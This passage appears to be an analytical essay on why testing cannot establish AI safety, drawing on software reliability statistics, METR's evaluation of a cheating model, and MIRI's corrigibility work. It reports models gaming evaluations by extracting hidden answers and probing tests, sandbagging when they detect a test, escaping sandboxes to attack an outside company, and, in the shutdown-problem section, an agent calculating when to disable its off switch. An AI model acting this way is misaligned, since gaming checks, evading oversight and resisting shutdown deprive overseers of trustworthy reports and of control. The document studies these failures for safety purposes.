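Two teams published this kind of argument in 1993. One of them, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA, also looked for ways round the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One way was to extrapolate from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell as programmers removed its bugs. If the trend had continued, the program would have met their target after programmers removed 23 bugs, but testers would have needed about 340,000 years to find the 23rd.

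Another way around the problem was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output most of them agreed on. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, and failed independently, two would hardly ever fail together. But programmers make similar mistakes, especially in handling difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli, who cited this experiment, concluded that statistical testing could not establish the reliability of life-critical software, with or without such redundancy.

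Littlewood and Strigini asked what somebody with no other information should believe after $t_0$ hours without a failure. On one reasonable way of representing ignorance, the chance of going another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Anyone who wants to be confident of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must be nearly that confident before the test begins.

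Engineers can sometimes justify such prior confidence. Littlewood and Strigini mention design methods based on well-understood theory, deliberate over-engineering and small changes to proven designs. These justify less confidence in software, because a tiny change in its input can produce a completely different output, and there is usually no equivalent of testing a beam with twice its normal load. A good track record does not add much either. If a method has worked in all of $n$ projects, and nothing else is known about its reliability, the chance that it will work in the next is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. A company that had built ten harmless models could be about 92% confident that the eleventh would be harmless, if it resembled the first ten.

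Littlewood and Strigini argued that even if engineers made software this reliable, they would not know it until the system had been in use for a very long time. This does not show that critical software is dangerous, but they recommended designing the software's surroundings so that nobody's life depends on such high reliability. British guidance for nuclear plants, for example, told engineers never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

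*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a follow-up by the same researchers, reaffirmed their earlier conclusion, although computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests. Testers now had more reason to doubt the simulator and the program that checks each answer. Similarly, AI developers can run an enormous number of tests but have trouble interpreting the results.

### When the assumptions fail

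The rule of three assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between the two. In one study they cite, training language models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that tests may also leave out the tools and permissions that a system has in practice. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when OpenAI staff began using a model built for long tasks, the model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI concluded that a test should match real use in length as well as in content.

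The runs also have to be independent. Testers often write one question and generate many variations, and a model that handles one variation will probably handle the rest. If each group contains $m$ variations, and results within a group have a correlation of $r$, a common approximation for the number of independent runs is

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

With 100 variations per question and a correlation of 0.5, 3 million runs provide only as much information as about 59,000 independent runs. This raises the upper limit on the failure rate from one in a million to about one in 20,000. The problem is worse when agents can communicate. The 1,200 agents that shared a message board before the attack on Hugging Face were in some ways closer to one trial than to 1,200 independent trials.

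Test results remain good evidence only if the system stays the same, but AI companies replace their models every few months. In September, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was less honest about what it had done. Good results for the old model would have been misleading evidence about the new one. Even a repair can make earlier test results unreliable, because a fix may introduce a new fault, as Littlewood and Strigini warned.

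Finally, testers have to recognise failures. If they notice only a fraction $d$ of them, a clean record over $n$ tests puts an upper limit of about $3/(dn)$ on the failure rate, so missing nine failures in ten makes the limit ten times as high. Reward hacking makes failures particularly hard to recognise, because a model that exploits the scoring program makes a failure look like a success. Testers may therefore miss the most failures in the models that are best at cheating.

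Some models can also tell that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that some models have deliberately performed below their ability in experiments. They caution that behaviour in experiments may not carry over to ordinary use. If a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise show how it behaves otherwise. If it recognised 90% of 3 million tests, the remaining 300,000 would support a limit of one in 100,000. Nobody knows the real percentage, and varying the questions won't help if something else gives the test away.

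### One model, three scores

METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, ran into several of these problems when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. As eWeek explained, it does not measure how long the model can keep running.

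The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the final tests would check. METR calculated the result in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
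| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating made the result this uncertain because it removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

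The best way to score the cheating depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants honest work should count it as failure, but someone worried about cyberattacks might not, since extracting hidden source code is evidence of a relevant skill. METR nevertheless judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI and other test scores from OpenAI. This expert judgement may well be right, but the time-horizon test could not settle the question.

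METR found some reassurance in the model's open cheating and in OpenAI's reports of other incidents, because they suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. That reassurance had limits, since OpenAI's monitoring did not cover the evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol helped to attack Hugging Face about two weeks later. METR also said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. This worry is reasonable, and it undermines the rule of three, under which every clean run is evidence of safety.

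OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR said their review didn't change its conclusions, but told readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

### When something is looking for the flaw

The rule of three assumes that failures happen by chance. Security specialists instead assume that someone is looking for ways to make the system fail, a way of thinking often called the security mindset.

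Suppose that one input in a million makes a model give dangerous help. An ordinary user would almost never come across one. An attacker trying inputs at random would need about 3 million attempts for a 95% chance of finding one, as would a developer testing at random, but the attacker could then use that input repeatedly or publish it. Few attackers would search at random. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people got round a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. The average failure rate in ordinary conversation is therefore a poor guide to how easily an attacker will succeed.

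The system itself may search for flaws. Training a model by reward is a search for behavior that scores well, which can include exploiting flaws in the scoring. Years of testing with random inputs might never have found the combination of security flaws that OpenAI's agents used to escape in July. A more capable agent is better at finding such flaws, so an unchanged environment that contained one model may not contain the next.

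Testers can also search for failures by red-teaming, in which people or AI systems play the attacker and adapt to what they find. This is far more informative than asking random questions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes assigning teams of the company's strongest models to try to escape from its sandboxes and reach the internet. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that an unsuccessful red team does not show that the risk is low, because the result depends on who is in the team, how many attempts they make and what tools they have. The next model a company trains may also be a better attacker than any model in its red team.

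For ordinary accidents, average performance is still the right thing to measure. A hospital needs to know what share of tumours its X-ray software misses, because no one is selecting cases to exploit the software's weaknesses. The security mindset matters most for misuse and loss of control.

### Slow releases, monitors and layers

Developers can fairly reply that they don't have to prove a system safe in advance if they start small and stop when something goes wrong. OpenAI did this with its long-running model. It paused access after the first failures, turned those failures into new tests, and then restored limited use. Littlewood and Strigini also accepted in 2011 that society might set a lower standard for a system's early use, as long as people treated this as a decision about acceptable risk and not as technical proof.

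Their formula implies that a company with no failures so far, and no other grounds for confidence, faces an even chance of its first failure each time it doubles the system's total use. Staged release therefore works well if the first failure is small, visible and reversible, but it gives much less protection against a failure that the company can't undo.

Monitoring can make failures smaller by catching them early. OpenAI improved its monitors by studying the Hugging Face attack, so a case from September tests them more fairly. In that case, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is fast, but the model was already online, and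 some attacks take less than 18 minutes.

A developer can also combine several safeguards, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If three layers each stop 99% of attacks, and fail independently, only one attack in a million gets past all three. But if one attack in a thousand exploits a weakness common to all three, the combined failure rate is about a thousand times higher. Knight and Leveson's programs had this problem, and AI safeguards could easily have it too, since companies use AI models to monitor other AI models. Bengio and colleagues note that even separately developed models may have the same vulnerabilities. Layers are still well worth having, but a developer can't estimate their combined failure rate just by multiplying the individual rates.

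### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to older safety-critical industries. Developers can use a safety case to combine tests with other reasons for confidence, and critics can dispute its specific claims. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes a version in which developers say which outcomes would be unacceptable, divide the system into parts and argue that no part is likely to cause such an outcome by itself. They then consider whether the parts could cause one together. A flow chart connects each claim to the claims that support it, sometimes with probabilities attached.

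On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* covers technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. The focus on training makes sense after a summer in which models caused trouble before their release. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity emerge as AI becomes more capable. Thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

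The conclusion of a safety case can be no more certain than the argument for it. Imagine that an engineer is 99% sure that a safety case is sound, and that a sound case would mean a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. If the case is unsound, the chance could be anything up to 100%, so a cautious estimate of the overall chance is slightly above 1%, almost all of it due to doubt about the case. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that such doubt is inevitable and that expert judgement will probably always play a large part in such cases.

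A developer could use any of the premises in this table, or preferably several, to support the claim that agents in a training run will not attack an outside company.

| Premise | What tests can show | What still needs theory |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the skill | It fails realistic hacking tasks | How to tell inability from deliberate underperformance |
| The agents can't get out | Red teams fail to escape | Why a more capable model would fail as well |
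| Monitors would catch them in time | The monitors catch staged attacks | When a model's written reasoning reveals what it is going to do |
| The model wouldn't try | It behaves well in a wide range of tests | How training shapes a model's aims, and whether they hold in new conditions |

Researchers could in principle support the last premise by examining the finished model instead of its behaviour, but *Safety Cases*, a web page with the same title as the 2024 paper, says that they must first better understand how models work inside. Bengio and colleagues find that current techniques for gaining that understanding are unreliable. They also say that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular kinds of harm. There is a separate dispute about whether theory could provide such assurances.

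While a model is in training, a developer can base much of the safety case on the other three premises. OpenAI says it relies heavily on containment at that stage because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, and it thinks frontier models should be trained without live internet access. But customers want agents that can browse the web, send messages and change files. As a company gives its agents that access, containment protects less, and the safety case depends more on the premise that the model won't try.

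## Has other engineering become safe without theory first?

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting an award at NIPS (now NeurIPS) for a paper he had written with Ben Recht ten years earlier. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, objected, as Synced (2017) reported. He argued that engineers have nearly always built working devices before anyone had a theory to explain them. His history is mostly right, but it only covers whether the devices worked, and some of them killed people for decades before they became safe.

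### The alchemy argument

Rahimi complained, according to Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others don't, and have no rigorous criteria for choosing one design over another. One of his examples was batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors suggested that it works by reducing changes in the distribution of those signals. Zachary Lipton and Steinhardt later pointed out that other researchers had repeated this speculation as fact, although some work suggests it is wrong. Rahimi also showed that changing the order in which a computer adds up numbers can greatly change the result of training. He thought alchemy was acceptable for photo-sharing services, but not for systems that affect health care and public debate.

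In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called Rahimi's charge insulting and wrong. He wrote that the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He thought this happened because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up complicated ones only once they become practically important. LeCun also considered Rahimi's attitude dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years because nobody could prove that training them would succeed, even though they worked well in practice. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else. If Rahimi was unhappy with the state of the theory, LeCun wrote, he should work on it.

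In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi accepted much of this. He said alchemical methods were important, but he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems so that researchers could teach each other what they had learned. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht explained that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, not more mathematics, and that they weren't asking anyone to slow down. They admitted that one of their examples was a software bug, in which a change in rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and made the program divide by zero.

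So LeCun was largely answering a demand for theory first, which Rahimi had not made. LeCun's point about neural networks is still good against people who do demand it, because a field that had insisted on proofs would probably have no deep learning today. He has kept to his view, and in VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* he mocked people who credit theory with "magical properties" and dismiss engineering.

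His list is weaker evidence than it looks. Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves about two decades before Hertz produced any, and Turing described a universal computer before anyone had built an electronic one. More importantly, most of the devices on the list were unlikely to kill their users. The obvious exceptions, the steam engine and the airplane, killed a great many people.

Cryptography also fits LeCun's argument poorly. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post about the exchange, compares cryptography before the work of Shannon, Diffie and Hellman to alchemy. For centuries, people trusted ciphers because they couldn't break them themselves, and other people later broke them. Daily use didn't expose the weakness, because an insecure cipher can still encrypt and decrypt messages correctly.

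### What deep-learning theory can predict

The most optimistic recent account of the theory is by Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They describe several regularities that researchers can already use. The best known is the scaling law, which relates a model's average error on new data, $L$, to the computing power used in training, $C$:

$$L = aC^{-b}.$$

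If $b$ is 0.05, ten times as much computing multiplies the error by $10^{-0.05}\approx 0.89$, a reduction of about 11%. A company can measure $a$ and $b$ on small models and forecast the error of a large one before paying to train it. But no one can reliably predict $b$ in realistic settings from theory alone.

Another regularity concerns the training process itself. Training moves a model's parameters downhill on a landscape in which height represents error. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature $\lambda$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the distance from the bottom, $\theta$, to

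$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta .$$

The distance shrinks only if $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$. In a steeper valley, each step overshoots by more than the last. Experimenters have found that when every step uses all the training data, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays there. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would settle near 200. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stops rising, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks. They have also worked out how to choose settings such as the learning rate on a small model and transfer them to a larger one.

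These are real predictions, and some save companies money. But Simon and colleagues concede that researchers do not fundamentally understand why some training algorithms work better than others, and that training and using large models is still "more alchemy than science". Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the known regularities usually apply only in closely related settings, whereas the law of gravity explains both an apple's fall and the Moon's orbit. Understanding is difficult because, although researchers can record every number in a neural network, too many of them interact for anyone to reason about.

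Simon and colleagues say the emerging theory emphasises accurate predictions of the average case over strict limits on the worst case, which matters even more for safety. A scaling law can be used to forecast how well a model will predict text, but not whether the model will break into another company's computers when it can't solve a task. Simon and colleagues expect that studying models at different levels will need different methods, and they compare these levels to physics, biology and psychology. A model's goals belong to the psychological level, which is furthest from their theory. They hope the theory will eventually support safety research, and think theorists could solve their main open problems within a decade.

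### A century of exploding boilers

The steam engine is LeCun's most useful example because its safety record is well documented. In *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (1994), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson used it as a warning about computers that control dangerous machinery. She was also one of the two people who ran the experiment with 27 versions of the same program.

James Watt kept his engines at low pressure, partly because he thought high pressure too dangerous. After Watt's patent ran out in 1800, Richard Trevithick in Britain and Oliver Evans in America built high-pressure engines, which were smaller for the same power and well suited to boats. Their boilers sometimes exploded. By 1838 explosions on steamboats had killed more than two thousand Americans.

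Leveson observed that engineers soon learned a good deal about how steam behaves in an engine, but knew little about how pressure builds up in a boiler, how corrosion affects boilers, or why they burst. One popular theory was that the water broke down into hydrogen, which exploded. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, members of the House of Representatives had virtually no information about boilers when they discussed banning high-pressure engines from steamboats in 1824, and the proposal lapsed.

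Some good precautions did not require a settled theory. As early as 1817, a British parliamentary committee recommended wrought-iron boilers, inspections and two safety valves, according to *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, an 1872 collection by the engineer Marten. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a society of Philadelphia craftsmen and inventors, used federal money to experiment on boilers. Its investigators disproved the hydrogen theory and found that crews' taps for checking the water level were unreliable.

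Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, but it was weak. According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed a new act in 1852. Under that act, passenger steamboats could not get their papers until they complied.

It is hard to say how much credit the law deserves. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of explosions and river traffic, found that the 1852 act sharply reduced explosions at first, while the 1838 act did not. But it also found that boilers had been getting steadily safer from the beginning, relative to the distance people travelled, and that federal research may have done more good than federal rules. This is fairly good evidence for LeCun's view, since builders were improving their boilers through practice. The official experts also made mistakes. Bernhardt's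 thesis, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008), is about a controversial safety device that the Treasury Department introduced after the 1852 act.

Boilers on land kept exploding. In Britain, the engineer William Fairbairn founded a public association to promote boiler safety, as Electric Scotland recounts. Although physicists had worked out thermodynamics decades earlier, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company recorded 365 explosions in the United States in 1897. After a boiler explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, the state adopted detailed rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers produced a national code in the following decade.

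A code of this kind uses quite simple theory. A cylindrical boiler with radius $r$ and walls of thickness $t$ bursts at a pressure of roughly

$$p = \frac{\sigma t}{r},$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the metal. With iron that breaks at 50,000 pounds per square inch, a quarter-inch wall and a radius of 20 inches, $p$ is 625 pounds per square inch. A code might allow a fifth of that, or 125. If corrosion then eats away half the wall, the boiler should still hold about 312. The margin allows for weak seams and bad iron, and inspectors look for corrosion before it has used the margin up.

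Boilers therefore became safe with only a partial theory. Thermodynamics, the theory on LeCun's list, explained how engines turn heat into work, but the boiler code depended more on knowledge of metal, rust and water levels. AI developers have no quantity like wall thickness that they could measure, put into a formula and double for safety.

Leveson thought computers had caused few serious accidents by 1994 because engineers had been cautious about letting them control dangerous equipment. She wanted people to keep introducing them at a responsible speed. If an industry drops that caution, its earlier record is weak evidence that it will stay safe.

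### The bridge and the airliner

Bridge designers have sometimes made their structures more dangerous by using a better theory. In the 1930s, an improved theory of how suspension bridges carry steady loads implied that their decks could be much thinner and more flexible. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State used such a deck, but their calculations left out how wind and a moving deck can reinforce each other's effects. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 40 miles per hour twisted the deck until it fell into the water. Nobody died, and a federal commission investigated the collapse. Designers of long bridges now routinely test models in wind tunnels.

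The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows the danger of trying to fix a fault before finding its cause. In January 1954, a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing 35 people. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers modified the parts they suspected, then resumed flights in March without knowing what had gone wrong. About two weeks later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

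Investigators at Farnborough then put an entire Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate flights. It split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights because of metal fatigue, the growth of tiny cracks under repeated stress. The manufacturer had previously tested conscientiously, putting a section of cabin through more than 15,000 cycles. But it had already used that section for a strength test at much higher pressure, which had stretched the metal around the window corners and made the section more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft in service.

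### When theory came first

Physicists could not responsibly have learned about nuclear chain reactions by letting a few run out of control in Chicago. Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor under the stands of a university sports ground there in 1942, and they knew beforehand what would separate a safe pile of uranium and graphite from a dangerous one. Let $k$ be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If a source supplies $S$ neutrons in each generation and $k$ is below 1, the total is about

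$$S(1+k+k^2+\cdots)=\frac{S}{1-k}.$$

At $k=0.9$ the pile multiplies the source by 10, and at $k=0.99$ by 100. The count grows without limit as $k$ approaches 1, so its reciprocal falls to zero. The physicists plotted a similar quantity as they added layers. This let them estimate, while the pile was still safely short of a self-sustaining reaction, how many layers they would need to reach one.

They also knew that a little under 1% of the neutrons emerge seconds or minutes late, so if $k$ rose only slightly above 1, the reaction would grow slowly enough for people to stop it. Fermi withdrew the last control rod in stages and compared the instrument readings with his predictions at each one. Even so, the team had an emergency rod and men standing by to flood the pile with a solution.

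AI companies also define thresholds for dangerous abilities, but they have no comparable graph. A model's score on today's tests does not show how much more training would make it dangerous, or whether it already is.

In the same year, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear bomb might set off a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. No experiment could safely test this. Hans Bethe's calculations soon persuaded the physicists that it was extremely unlikely, and the first bomb test went ahead in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller analysis in 1946. They argued that at every temperature $T$,

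$$\text{energy gained from fusion}(T) < \text{energy lost as radiation}(T),$$

so the fire would go out. Because nobody had measured the reaction rates they needed, they deliberately assumed high ones. Engineers make the same kind of cautious assumption when they prove that a control program will keep aircraft apart. Even so, they thought the argument complicated enough, and the experimental evidence thin enough, to call for more work.

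Nuclear weapons scientists had much less success in predicting the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and the designers had counted on only the lighter kind to produce tritium, which feeds the fusion reaction. They had treated lithium-7 as practically inert. In fact, fast neutrons split it:

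$$^{7}\text{Li}+n\;\rightarrow\;{}^{4}\text{He}+{}^{3}\text{H}+n.$$

This produced more tritium and released a neutron. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died.

The two calculations differed partly in method. The bomb's designers made a best estimate, which an omitted reaction could easily upset. The atmosphere calculation was meant to show that even cautious assumptions left a margin of safety. But a cautious assumption about a known reaction does not protect against a reaction nobody has thought of. A developer who proves that an AI system is safe would face the same problem if the proof left out something important about the world.

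### Conditions for learning from failure

Engineers can look for hazards before an accident happens, even without a complete theory, using methods such as those for the X-ray software. Leveson (2020) wrote in *Safety III* that the popular account of safety engineers as mainly reacting to accidents has little or no resemblance to what they have done for at least 70 years. But engineers did develop much of their knowledge from accidents, and they could do so only because the accidents were of a helpful kind.

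| What helped | In the older cases | In AI systems today | What people dispute about future systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures were local | One boat, bridge or aircraft was lost at a time | Usually true, but every copy of a model has the same faults | Whether harm would stay within one system or company |
| Failures were visible | Nobody could overlook an explosion | A break-in usually comes to light, but subtly bad advice may not | Whether capable systems would conceal what they were doing |
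| Engineers could repeat them | They could burst another boiler or tank-test another fuselage | Developers can rerun a saved model thousands of times | Whether lessons from one model would apply to a more capable one |
| Society survived them | Hundreds could die, but others could rebuild | True so far | Whether one failure could be irrecoverable |
| Somebody had to investigate | Legislatures and official inquiries took up the worst cases | Companies largely decide what outsiders may examine | Whether governments will require independent inquiries |

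AI developers can reproduce a failure more easily than the Comet's investigators could. They don't have to recover wreckage from the sea, and they can change one detail at a time to see which one matters. They can also go back through their training records, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. But AI companies have less time to use what they learn. An effective American steamboat law came half a century after the first high-pressure engines, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within months.

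Independent investigation is probably the weakest of these conditions at present. METR and Redwood could examine the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI let them, and only within agreed limits. At Farnborough, investigators discovered that the manufacturer's own test had been misleading, which they could hardly have done had they been limited to the wreckage. Governments could give investigators similar powers to examine AI accidents without any advance in theory.

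Even with better investigations of accidents, we wouldn't know whether society would survive the worst failures. People who expect AI to improve gradually can reasonably hope that small accidents will come before large ones and teach developers how to prevent them. Others think that a sufficiently capable system might leave no one able to investigate. If there is a serious chance that they are right, steam boilers, which became safer after many had exploded, are a worse precedent than the first nuclear test, before which physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

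## Must a theory of alignment come before powerful systems?

The physicists who calculated that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere had a theory to work from. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has argued in more detail than anyone that AI developers need a comparable theory before they build systems much more capable than people. Its argument is a good reason not to build a system that nobody could correct, but a weaker reason to expect mathematicians to work out a safe design in advance. MIRI no longer expects them to do so in time.

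MIRI moved from public outreach to mathematics in 2013, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out its research programme the following year. "Agent foundations" is mathematical research on how an ideal goal-directed system would reason, choose and accept correction. Their case for doing this research before anyone builds very capable AI rests on four claims:

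1. Very capable systems will pursue goals, and most goals would bring them into conflict with people.
2. Methods that keep a weak system safe may fail on a strong one.
3. The first serious failure of a strong system may be impossible to recover from.
4. Testing can't bridge the gap between weak and strong systems, so people need to understand in advance why a design will behave well.

Soares and Fallenstein based the first claim on instrumental convergence, which does not require an AI to be malicious or crave power. They expected a capable system to resist correction and compete with people for resources.

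In *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015), Soares illustrated how tests can mislead with an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, and let a program search for a design by trial and error. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer instead of generating its own. Soares pointed out that tests on a simulated board would have missed this if the simulation included only the features that the experimenters thought relevant. He expected a smarter search to find stranger solutions, and called extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient".

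The claim about irrecoverable failure matters most, because if it is false, developers could learn from their mistakes as boiler makers did. A commenter in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an online discussion, distinguished between failures that people can observe and learn from and a failure that "kills the observer".

### Solving a problem in principle

For any powerful system, Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know exactly what problem it is meant to solve and why that particular system should be expected to solve it. They accepted that nobody could answer the second question before the system existed, but thought theorists could start on the first.

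They took computer chess as their precedent. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by working through every possible continuation. No computer could have finished the calculation, but later programmers could see from his description what their shortcuts had to approximate. Deep Blue, a practical program, beat the world champion more than four decades after Shannon's description.

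Soares applied the same test to alignment by asking what nobody could do even with a computer the size of Jupiter. His example was a program that fills the universe with as much diamond as possible. He said programmers would know how to write a program that gets a high score from an indestructible box. It would consider every possible hypothesis about how the box works, discard those that didn't fit its observations, and choose the actions that would score best under the remaining hypotheses. If the box were breakable, however, the program's best plan would probably be to open it and change the score.

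A program built to make diamonds has to identify them in its own picture of the world, rather than rely on a score, and it has to keep identifying them after it discovers that atoms are made of smaller particles. Soares thought nobody could write such a program even with unlimited computing power. Modern language models have learned something like a concept of diamond without anyone programming it in, which he did not anticipate in that essay. But developers still can't reliably find such a concept inside a model and make it the model's goal.

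Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, defended this style of research in "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a fictional dialogue on MIRI's website. It is set in a world that has aeroplanes but no theory of how planets move. Alfonso wants to point a craft at the Moon and steer as he goes. Beth works on how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. She doesn't expect anyone to reach the Moon by cannon, but she argues that anyone who knew how to get there would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

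In our world the answer takes one line. The ball stays in orbit at the surface if gravity supplies exactly the acceleration needed to bend its path around the Earth:

$$\frac{v^2}{R}=g,\qquad v=\sqrt{gR}\approx\sqrt{9.8\times 6{,}370{,}000}\approx 7{,}900\text{ metres per second}.$$

This illustrates well how people can learn something real from an unrealistic problem. But Newton worked out the mechanics with careful records of how actual planets moved, whereas MIRI's researchers in 2014 had no advanced AI to observe.

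Yudkowsky also has Beth say that a plan will definitely fail unless someone can argue rigorously that it should work in principle. This claim is much stronger than anything Soares and Fallenstein needed. Deep learning works even though it did not meet that standard, but making a system work is easier than making sure it never does something terrible.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its chapter on how companies approach alignment is called "An Alchemy, Not a Science", according to the *Resources for Chapter 11* page on the book's website. Rahimi had used the same comparison to ask for better experiments, but Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to stop trying to build superintelligence. They think the science is possible, and on another page of the website, *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, they reject the idea that intelligence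 is beyond human understanding.

### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem, which Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong analysed in "Corrigibility" (2015), is the best short example of what this research produces. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or turn it off. The shutdown problem is how to give an agent preferences that make it shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it any reason to prevent or cause the pressing.

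Suppose an agent scores its prospects in points. It expects 10 points if its operators leave it running and 3 if they switch it off, and it thinks they will press the button with probability $p$. If it leaves the button alone, it expects

$$10(1-p)+3p = 10-7p .$$

If it gives up $c$ points to disable the button, its expected score is $10-c$. Disabling the button therefore raises its expected score whenever $c$ is less than $7p$. If its estimated probability of a press is one half, it will give up as much as 3.5 points to prevent one.

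An obvious repair is to pay the agent for being switched off. With a payment of $\theta$ points, it expects

$$10(1-p)+(3+\theta)p = 10+(\theta-7)p .$$

If $\theta$ is 7, the agent expects 10 points whatever its operators do, and has no reason to interfere. The value has to be exact, because an agent that gets 6 points still resists, and one that gets 8 has a reason to alarm its operators into pressing the button. It also has to change with the agent's expectations. If the agent thinks of a plan worth 12 points, $\theta$ has to rise to 9.

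Armstrong called this method utility indifference, and Soares and Fallenstein described it as only a partial solution. An agent that is indifferent to being switched off also has no reason to keep the switch working. If it could raise its score from 10 points to 10.1 by using the switch's wiring for something else, it would. If it built a second agent to help with its work, it would have no reason to give that agent a switch.

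The designers could reward the agent for maintaining the switch, but they would then have to define a working switch, and the agent would benefit from any gap in the definition. Soares and Fallenstein similarly objected to penalties for deception because they expected an agent to find ways to deceive people without meeting the technical definition. They also doubted that uncertainty about human values, the basis of Russell's proposal for the off switch, would be enough. An uncertain agent may let people correct its guesses about what they want, but if its method of learning from them is faulty, it could still resist changes to that method.

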